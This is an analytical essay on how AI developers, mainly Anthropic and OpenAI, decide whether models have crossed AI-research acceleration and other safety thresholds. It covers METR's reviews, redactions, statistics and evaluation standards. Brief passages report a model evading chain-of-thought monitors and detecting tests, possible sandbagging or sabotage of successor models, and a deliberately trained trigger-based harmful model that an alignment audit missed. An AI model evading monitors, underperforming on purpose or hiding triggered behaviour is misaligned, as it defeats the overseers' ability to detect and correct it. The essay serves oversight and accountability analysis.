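Mythos Preview made training code run 52 times as fast, but that is little evidence of how fast Anthropic as a whole is progressing, because building a model mostly involves other work. Even doubling every researcher's output might not double progress, and Anthropic's policy notes that it "is not the same idea". If researchers designed twice as many experiments but the company had no more computing power to run them, many of the experiments would have to wait.

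To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic needs scores on one scale for several models released at different times. It uses its capability index, the AECI, but this method is slow to detect a change. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, a doubling would add only 3.4 points to the trend's usual gain in the first three months and 6.8 in the first six. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend in April, and Anthropic still couldn't tell whether the difference was a one-time jump.

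Surveying staff is quicker but less reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing the sample size, the question wording and METR's earlier research on how badly people answer such questions. It also thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it.

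### Just under 2 in July

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing faster than linearly, but that Anthropic said this fell short of "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". The company was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

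METR also reviewed this section with access to the unredacted report, and published its findings on November 5. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

"Less than a factor of 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.2. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so readers of the public report needed to know how close the figure was to 2. METR concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

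### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a much larger assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, which it had worked on from August 12 to October 29. ETV Bharat notes that METR takes no payment for such work, although developers give it free access to their models.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what it could see. Anthropic provided:

- benchmark and index scores for unreleased models
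- historical data on the efficiency of its training methods
- figures on computing power, headcount and the amount of code its teams produced
- internal surveys and documents on research that AI had done autonomously
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics

METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, who it believed knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. These employees collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR could not have done the work in eleven weeks without such help, but as a result Anthropic's own staff prepared some of the evidence.

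The main result is that index scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was less certain. It thought Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models.

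METR doesn't seem to have sought this result. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, those who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what employees had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

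The polls and the index don't necessarily contradict each other. Suppose that half of the work consists of tasks that staff now do 12 times as fast, and the other half consists of things AI can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish:

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) = 1.85

Staff could therefore be right about their own tasks while the company progressed less than twice as fast.

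### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public version omits METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, its detailed description of the data, and the forecasts for future models that Anthropic had shared. METR could still say what kinds of access it had received and whether its conclusions depended on redacted material. It warned that the public must rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

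Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help other developers accelerate too. Both reasons are plausible, and the second does not depend on Anthropic's commercial interests. But the redactions also cover the evidence that could show whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz would like Congress to see the whole report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

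The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Outsiders can at least discuss the index trend, because Anthropic has published scores. They have much less information about how much of the trend is due to AI, which is also a condition of the threshold.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR estimated that AI use caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that causes other than AI had played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

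Excluding compute leaves several other explanations. Anthropic might have hired unusually good researchers or collected better training data, or someone might have had an idea about training that they would have had without AI. METR had data on headcount and on the efficiency of training methods, so it could look into some of these. But a reader of the public report can't follow the reasoning from those data to the 80% figure.

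AI mostly helped people rather than replacing them. METR understood that models could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life". So Anthropic was still some way from the part of its threshold about replacing all its researchers.

A factor of 1.9 exceeds the old pace by 0.9, and 80% of that excess is 0.72. Adding only AI's contribution to the old pace gives an AI-attributable factor of 1.72, compared with the factor of 2 needed for a doubling.

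But the policy also compares the pace with what Anthropic would expect without AI. The other causes added 0.18, so without AI's contribution the company would now be progressing at 1.18 times the old pace. Compared with that, AI makes it 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.61 times as fast. With T for the overall factor and s for AI's share of the excess, the general formula is:

factor compared with no AI = T / (1 + (1 − s) × (T − 1))

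| AI's share of the excess | Old pace plus AI's contribution | Pace compared with no AI | Overall factor at which AI doubles the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.45 | 1.31 | none |
| 80% | 1.72 | 1.61 | 2.67 |
| 100% | 1.90 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

If AI caused only half of the excess, it could never double the pace on this comparison, however fast Anthropic progressed, because the other causes would also raise the pace without AI. If AI caused 80% of the excess, the overall factor would have to reach 2.67 for AI to have doubled the pace.

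Anthropic probably doesn't intend such a strict test. It separately requires that automation plausibly account for a "substantial part" of the doubling, which would be unnecessary if the baseline already included every other cause. On the looser reading, the baseline is roughly the old trend, the relevant number is the overall factor of 1.9, and 80% easily counts as a substantial part.

The choice of reading matters more than most of the statistical uncertainty. Anthropic was well short of its threshold in October on the strict reading, but on the looser one it was too close to tell from the data whether Anthropic had reached it.

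### Mythos 5.2 at 1.88

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9. It wrote in the system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic believed that using it internally "does not accelerate our aggregate AI R&D progress by a factor of 2".

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's point estimate was a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of Anthropic's 100 refits of the trend gave a factor of 2 or more.

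We can check how likely it is that 1.88 conceals a true value above 2. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, and if we assume that the errors follow a normal distribution on that scale, the interval covers 3.92 standard errors:

standard error = (ln 2.28 − ln 1.62) / 3.92 = 0.087

distance from 1.88 to 2 = (ln 2 − ln 1.88) / 0.087 = 0.71 standard errors

A normal variable is more than 0.71 standard errors above its mean about 24% of the time. The 32 refits suggest a somewhat higher chance, partly because the interval is longer above 1.88 than below it, even on the logarithmic scale. Estimating the standard error from only the upper half raises the chance to 26%. The rest of the gap could be luck, because a count from 100 refits can easily be off by several percentage points. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a wider interval, and the same calculation gives a 37% chance that the true value is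 above 2.

These percentages reflect only the uncertainty in fitting the trend, not uncertainty about the choice of benchmarks or whether the baseline period was unusually slow. The agreement between 1.88 and 1.9 is also less reassuring because METR and Anthropic both used Anthropic's index.

With a standard error of 0.087, Anthropic could rule out a doubling at 95% confidence only if its estimate were below about 1.73, and could show one only if the estimate were above about 2.31. With an interval of this width, the factor of 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card would have been just low enough to rule out a doubling, but 1.88 falls between the two thresholds and is inconclusive.

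### The objections from Mowshowitz and Cotra

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic had to treat Mythos 5.2 as having met the threshold of 2, because almost a third of the refits reach it and the company therefore can't rule out that the true value is above 2. The system card also cites limitations of the model as reasons for the decision, but he thinks they would not be very hard to overcome and accuses Anthropic of "grasping at straws".

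Mowshowitz is right that the figures don't support a confident statement that progress has less than doubled, but it is less clear that Anthropic broke its own rule. "Observe or expect" refers to something the company has found or predicts, and a chance of 24% to 37% is not an observation that progress has doubled. Mowshowitz applies the precautionary standard that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4 in biology. That standard is more cautious and perhaps better, but the wording of this threshold doesn't clearly require it.

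The word "expect" is a bigger problem for Anthropic's position. The system card's statement about internal use of Mythos 5.2 covers whether that model had already doubled the pace of progress, but not whether Anthropic expected a doubling. By November 9, Anthropic's factor had been rising, METR had found no major bottleneck that would slow progress in the next 12 months, and Anthropic had a stronger model in development.

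Mowshowitz also thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it below 2, since the early version that METR tested was stronger at AI research. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic wanted to limit what customers could do, as it had with Fable 5. Weakening the public version also doesn't slow Anthropic's own research if employees can still use the stronger one.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, objected before the release. Based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". Most of the relevant researchers in METR's companion review leaned the other way, but they were judging the situation in July and she was writing in November, so the two views don't contradict each other. Still, her objection shows that someone familiar with METR's work could read 1.9 as meeting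 a threshold of 2.

McCandlish responded more guardedly to METR's report. He said many of its conclusions matched his own, but it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood relative to its policy.

### Meeting the threshold by expectation

The first answer came in Anthropic's share prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions of one paragraph in it:

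| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | It had missed an acceleration in this way before, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic said in the last version that it made this decision "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not base the decision on its observations of current models. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

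The system card from the previous day and the prospectus are therefore compatible. Anthropic judged in the system card that one model had not doubled its progress, and said in the prospectus that it expected later models to do so. But anyone who read only the system card would have believed that Anthropic was still below the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

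Basing the decision on expectation let Anthropic make it early. Anthropic had just admitted that it recognized one acceleration only afterwards, so waiting for a clear measurement would have been a poor plan. But outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a trend. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when, and its redactions kept METR from publishing Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

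The date matters because almost any AI developer could say that it expects AI to double its rate of progress eventually. If one company's overall factor rises by 1% a month from 1.88, it reaches 2 in a little over six months. If another's rises by 3% a month from the same level, it takes about two months. Both companies could truthfully say they expect a doubling, but the second has much less time to prepare.

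Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. He suggested that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that this research might be close to fully automated by the end of that year. That would bring Anthropic near the other part of its threshold, which is AI replacing its researchers. But the forecast assumes that a short trend will continue well beyond the range of the data.

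### What the threshold changes at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to stop developing models when it meets the threshold. Zinner says the company instead plans a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it would record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous goals, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside participants in its reward programme do.

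This monitoring addresses a problem Anthropic raised in the prospectus. If Claude does more of the research, the company might lose sight of processes that then become hard for any group of people to understand and control. Acceleration could also become harder to measure, because METR relied partly on interviews with people who knew how the work was done.

By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed the start of training on its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a security incident was not the reason for the delay. Dozens of technical employees had moved to safety and security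 work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

Anthropic also planned to try waiting 14 days after an advanced model finished training before using it in research on future models. This addresses the risk more directly than delaying public release, because a model can accelerate Anthropic's research without any customer using it. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If progress is twice as fast as before, the company loses about as much progress in a 14-day wait as it used to make in four weeks.

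### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is High for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this from either an AI agent that is better than human research scientists or new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months.

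In November 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High threshold for self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol had not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as calling Astra its first externally released model to meet this threshold, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had met it earlier. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting the result "rather than dodging".

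OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, so self-improvement was the only field in which it judged that one model had reached a threshold and the other had not. In OpenAI's judgement, a model can find and exploit flaws well enough to be Critical for cybersecurity without being as useful to a researcher as a good engineer. Both jobs involve long stretches of programming, but a research engineer often has to decide whether an unexpected result means anything, whereas it is clear whether an exploit works.

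Sol's lower rating is weak evidence of the pace of research at OpenAI, because the company's researchers can use Astra, and one sufficiently capable model is enough to accelerate their work. Anthropic's threshold avoids this problem because it applies to the whole company's progress, but that makes it much harder to determine which model crossed it.

The two companies' thresholds also require different amounts of acceleration. Suppose that giving each researcher an engineer doubles the technical staff, and that doubling the staff makes progress 1.4 times as fast. OpenAI's High threshold would then correspond to a speedup factor of 1.4, compared with 2 for Anthropic's threshold and 5 for OpenAI's Critical threshold. The 1.4 is invented, and the companies use different baselines, but the order is probably right.

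Anthropic would almost certainly have reached OpenAI's High threshold before November. Its employees said they were 12 times as productive with its best model, and even if they exaggerated severalfold, the model was probably more help than one extra engineer would be. Anthropic would still have been far from the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's definition of Critical. If each company announced that it had "met its AI research threshold", the two announcements therefore wouldn't be directly comparable.

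OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to both models and tightened its internal security, partly because of the risk of a model acting against its instructions. Mowshowitz acknowledges the extra monitoring and alignment checks but doubts they would be enough when it matters most. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It also showed more signs of detecting when OpenAI was testing it.

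Both findings matter more for self-improvement than for most other thresholds. If a model helps to build its successor, OpenAI needs to notice when the model does the work badly on purpose. A model that recognises tests could behave well only during them. According to Mowshowitz, monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning can probably catch particular attempts at sabotage for now.

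## What a threshold decision should show

Anthropic has not said what result would have put Mythos 5.2 in Tier 2 for cybersecurity or at CB-2 for biology. Critics complained of the same omission with much weaker models. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, reviewed the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually published scores without explaining why those scores meant a model was safe, or what scores would have changed their minds.

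### Scores without a pass mark

One of his examples is OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological weapons. On one of the four biology tests it reported, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI didn't explain why a model with these scores was still below the threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI argued that its models were not good enough at professional-level capture-the-flag exercises to be dangerous. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI never said what percentage it would consider dangerous.

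Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the bottleneck stages of making a weapon. The company published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Readers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind thought the model was worse than an expert or that it would be safe even if it were better than one.

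Anthropic set limits for many of its tests, but it mostly didn't explain what those limits meant or which tests the decision depended on. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, it called its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, saturated and no longer valid for ruling a model out. In its next report, on Claude 4, it wrote that its models were below the threshold and didn't mention its earlier judgment of the test.

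A published limit means little if the developer can choose the test conditions afterwards. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got 0.72. Outside researchers used better elicitation to raise a Meta model's score on one set of cybersecurity tasks from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta's tests had not shown the model to be safe, but doesn't think it was dangerous.

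### Staff surveys as evidence

As its AI research tests became saturated, Anthropic came to rely on surveying its own staff. It would count Claude Opus 4.5 as below the threshold if most respondents thought the model couldn't do a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt objected that a model could easily meet both conditions and still be over the threshold. If a quarter of the staff thought the model could replace a junior researcher, that would be strong evidence that it might, yet the model would still count as below the threshold. Greenblatt agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but mainly because of other evidence, such as METR's time horizon. He wanted Anthropic to publish the exact questions and to make sure respondents had used the model for more than a week or two.

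In the survey on Mythos Preview, 1 of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Another 4 thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic called these results consistent with the model not being able to do the job. In *Claude Mythos* (2026), Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic should instead have asked whether the results were inconsistent with the model being able to do it. He thought Anthropic had shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the job, but hadn't settled whether Mythos Preview could.

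With so few respondents, the details of a survey matter. Anthropic suspected that the Mythos Preview numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the answers with the respondents, as the previous model's numbers had. In the survey on Opus 4.6, one person never directly answered a key question, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

A numerical example illustrates Mowshowitz's distinction. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, then gets a survey result that would occur 60% of the time if the model were below it. If the same result would occur 30% of the time with a model that had crossed, the chance of a crossing falls only to 5.3%. If it would occur only 3% of the time, the chance falls to 0.6%. The result is equally consistent with a model below the threshold in both cases, but in the second it is much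 stronger evidence that the model is below it.

### The developers' reply

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic acknowledges that its decision "involves judgment calls", because the model had saturated many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored tests. That left Anthropic with trends in performance, which it calls "highly noisy and backward-looking", and reports from its own staff, which it calls subjective and not necessarily reliable. Under its new policy, Anthropic puts less emphasis on whether a particular test can rule a threshold in or out. It combines automated tests, uplift trials, attacks by outside experts and other assessments, and a senior officer makes the final decision.

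Fixed limits do go out of date, as Anthropic's limit on the training-code task did within six months. It is also harder for a model to hide a problem from many tests than from one. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, accepts that a model would find it very difficult to hide a severe problem from so many tests under such different conditions. But two months earlier, while agreeing with the release of Opus 4.6, he had complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) that Anthropic was relying on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions".

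The reply explains why one score can't settle the question, but a developer could still say in advance which combination of results would. If that combination turned out to be a bad choice, the developer could change it and explain why.

Anthropic came close to doing this in April. Its staff said Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic estimated they would need roughly ten times that gain to double the company's overall progress, which implies a limit of about 40. By the autumn, staff were reporting a factor of 12 with the best internal model, and METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. The comparison is rough, but a limit of 40 now looks much too high. Outsiders can see this only because Anthropic published its estimate.

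A definition can also be too loose to check a decision against. Anthropic conceded in April that under "a very literal reading" of CB-2, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help to the people it was worried about, but said this was not the kind of help it had meant. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't use a definition to check a decision if the developer doesn't apply it literally.

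### How few thresholds are numbers

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and the median was 18%. On numerical capability thresholds, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Most used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI was one of the exceptions, because its Critical threshold for self-improvement specifies a fivefold acceleration. No company scored above 10% on numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

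The study rates companies' promises, so a company could score well with a precise threshold that is far too high. Its score for Anthropic is based on the May 2025 policy, which predates the 2026 rewrite.

Companies can drop a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but people outside the company could only raise that question because they had seen the draft.

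### Naming the result in advance

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts, for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. Developers that follow it state which results, if any, would rule a dangerous capability in or out. They also state which results would show their overall conclusion to be wrong ("falsification" conditions) and disclose whether they registered these conditions beforehand.

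Other criteria cover the problems that Stein-Perlman found. The developer should identify the exact model version, describe how it elicited the model's capabilities, give the number of runs and the uncertainty, and compare the model with people or explain why it can't. It should also predict how well models will do in the near future, and report how long its staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

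For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could have announced that it would treat the model as having reached CB-2 if its planning reports averaged at least 5 out of 10 for feasibility. It could also have predicted the next model's score. If it predicted 3 and the model got 4.5, readers would know that scores were still below 5 but rising faster than Anthropic had expected.

STREAM is a standard for reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a bad test or an absurdly high limit. The words "if any" also allow the developer to state that no result on a given test would rule anything out. Even that statement would be useful, because with it, readers of the Claude 4 report would have known to ignore LAB-Bench.

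Developers could set such limits at each stage of the Frontier Model Forum's sequence of tests, which runs from benchmark comparisons that need few resources to full simulations. They could decide in advance what result at each stage would let them stop testing.

### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, so that it has time to respond before a model becomes dangerous. The gap between the two has to cover whatever progress models might make before the next test. If the critical level corresponds to a score of 50%, the formula behind the capability index gives the right place for the alert:

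alert score = 1 / (1 + exp(a × g))

Here a is the slope of the test and g is the number of index points that models gain between tests. For a developer that tests every three months, the formula gives these alert scores:

| Pace of progress | Test with a slope of 0.22 | Test with a slope of 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's old rate, 13.6 points a year | 32% | 8% |
| 1.9 times that rate | 19% | 1% |

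The Firefox results seemed to require the steeper slope. Opus 4.6 scored 0.8% on that test, so even an alert set at 1% wouldn't have triggered before the next model scored 72%. Alert thresholds work much better on tests where scores rise gradually.

Threshold decisions also depend on regular testing. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of twelve companies scored 10% or less on committing to a testing schedule. Naver, a South Korean company with a low total score, did well on this criterion because it promises to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

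### Outside review

A developer that both sets the limits and judges the results can favour its own model in either task. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors check developers' safety claims using non-public information. The auditors should be able to choose their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the company's. Their conclusions should lapse when an important assumption no longer holds, for instance because the company has changed the model.

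Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

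METR's reviews of Anthropic depended heavily on the terms of access. Anthropic's employees prepared some of the evidence, and the company redacted much of the fullest report. Brundage and colleagues would allow redactions in the public version of a report but give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Several of them work for METR and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing.

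### What no set of tests can certify

Even an auditor with unlimited access to a model's answers would face a mathematical limit. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies black-box testing, in which the tester sees a program's answers but not how it works. The program takes n-bit inputs, of which there are 2ⁿ, and the tester wants to know how many make it fail. In a threshold decision, an input that causes a failure could be a prompt that brings out a dangerous ability.

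Wu and colleagues prove that a tester with T tries can't reliably estimate the number of failures to within M if

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²

In the proof, a coin toss decides whether the program never fails (heads) or fails on a randomly placed block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs (tails). Under the condition above, the tests hit the block at most a quarter of the time. When they miss it, the tester sees only correct answers, as with the perfect program, and so has to give the same estimate for both. The true numbers of failures are 0 and 2M + 1, so any estimate is off by more than M for at least one of them. The tester's estimate is therefore off by more than M at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 of the time.

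A 40-bit input has about 1.1 trillion possible values. If 1,001 of them cause a failure, a million tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding one. Knowing that the program is small doesn't help, because a program needs only two comparisons to check whether an input is inside a block of consecutive values.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model to behave harmfully only after a particular trigger, such as opening a memory file it had already opened several times. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's alignment audit failed to detect this behavior.

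Despite the theorem, a tester can still estimate a model's average failure rate without knowing how the model works. If 300 randomly chosen tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but only for the kind of task sampled. Wu and colleagues show that if several environments have nothing in common, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of environments. Three hundred tests on browsers may therefore provide very little evidence about how often a model fails at power plant tasks.

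The theorem also doesn't prevent ruling a capability in, because one working exploit proves that a model can write one. And it applies to the programs that are hardest to test. An easier case is a program that checks whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. If it uses the wrong set, it gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests will almost certainly expose it. A general skill like exploit writing is probably closer to this case, since a model that has the skill will usually show it on many targets. But nobody has proved that, and Wu and colleagues expect, though they haven't proved, that their negative result extends to neural networks.

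Models may also recognise tests or underperform in them, which Redwood Research considers plausible for Mythos Preview. This possibility weakens a conclusion that a model lacks an ability more than a conclusion that it has one, because an ability is easier to hide than to fake.

### How likely is too likely?

If tests can't reduce the probability of a crossing to zero, a developer has to decide what probability it will accept. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, F the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and M the cost of missing a real crossing. The expected costs of the two possible mistakes are:

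treat the threshold as crossed: (1 − p) × F

treat it as not crossed: p × M

Treating the threshold as crossed does less expected harm when p, the probability that it has been crossed, is greater than F / (F + M), where F is the harm from needless safeguards and M is the harm from a missed crossing. If M is 19 times F, the developer should treat the threshold as crossed whenever p is above 1/20, or 5%.

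A developer can be 90% sure that a model is below a threshold and still be right, as a precaution, to treat it as past the threshold. When OpenAI said in August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it didn't need to think this was likely.

A developer can also use the rule to work out how strong its evidence has to be. If it initially thinks a crossing is 30% likely, lowering that probability below 5% takes a result that is more than eight times as likely from a model below the threshold as from one above it. A result only twice as likely would lower the probability to 18%. By doing this calculation before testing, the developer can specify which result would count as disconfirming.

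Anthropic has a threshold for doubled progress, and the estimates from November implied a 24% to 37% chance that the company's progress had already doubled. Under the rule, at a 24% chance, treating the threshold as not crossed makes sense only if missing a crossing would do less than about 3.2 times as much harm as needless safeguards. At 37%, the limit is 1.7 times.

But developers rarely publish a probability. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, and released the public version with the same biological safeguards as before. With a 5% cutoff, readers can't tell whether that was the right decision, because "some uncertainty" could mean a 2% or a 20% chance that the model had reached CB-2.

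The cost of a missed crossing is even harder to estimate, because most missed crossings would probably not end in disaster. Suppose needless safeguards cost $100 million and the disaster would cost $100 billion:

| Chance that a missed crossing leads to the disaster | Expected cost of a missed crossing | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | 1% |
| 1% | $1 billion | 9% |
| 0.1% | $100 million | 50% |

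Experts could easily disagree about the first column by a factor of a hundred. Companies' frameworks don't help. Stelling and colleagues found none that states acceptable risk as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't say what probability of it is acceptable.

The developer pays for most needless safeguards, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a missed crossing. If a missed crossing does 19 times as much harm as needless safeguards, but the company counts only a tenth of that harm, its cutoff rises from 5% to 34%. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to set the cutoff, or at least see it.

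The rule is easiest to apply when safeguards are cheap. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, but it applied strong filters against biological misuse anyway. Its system card explains that the company may put less effort into establishing whether a model has crossed the threshold when safeguards like these are already in place. Anthropic can't take this approach to automated research if the only adequate safeguard is to slow the research down, which would be very expensive for the company. The estimate of p therefore matters most for the automated research threshold, where Anthropic's tests have also become least informative.
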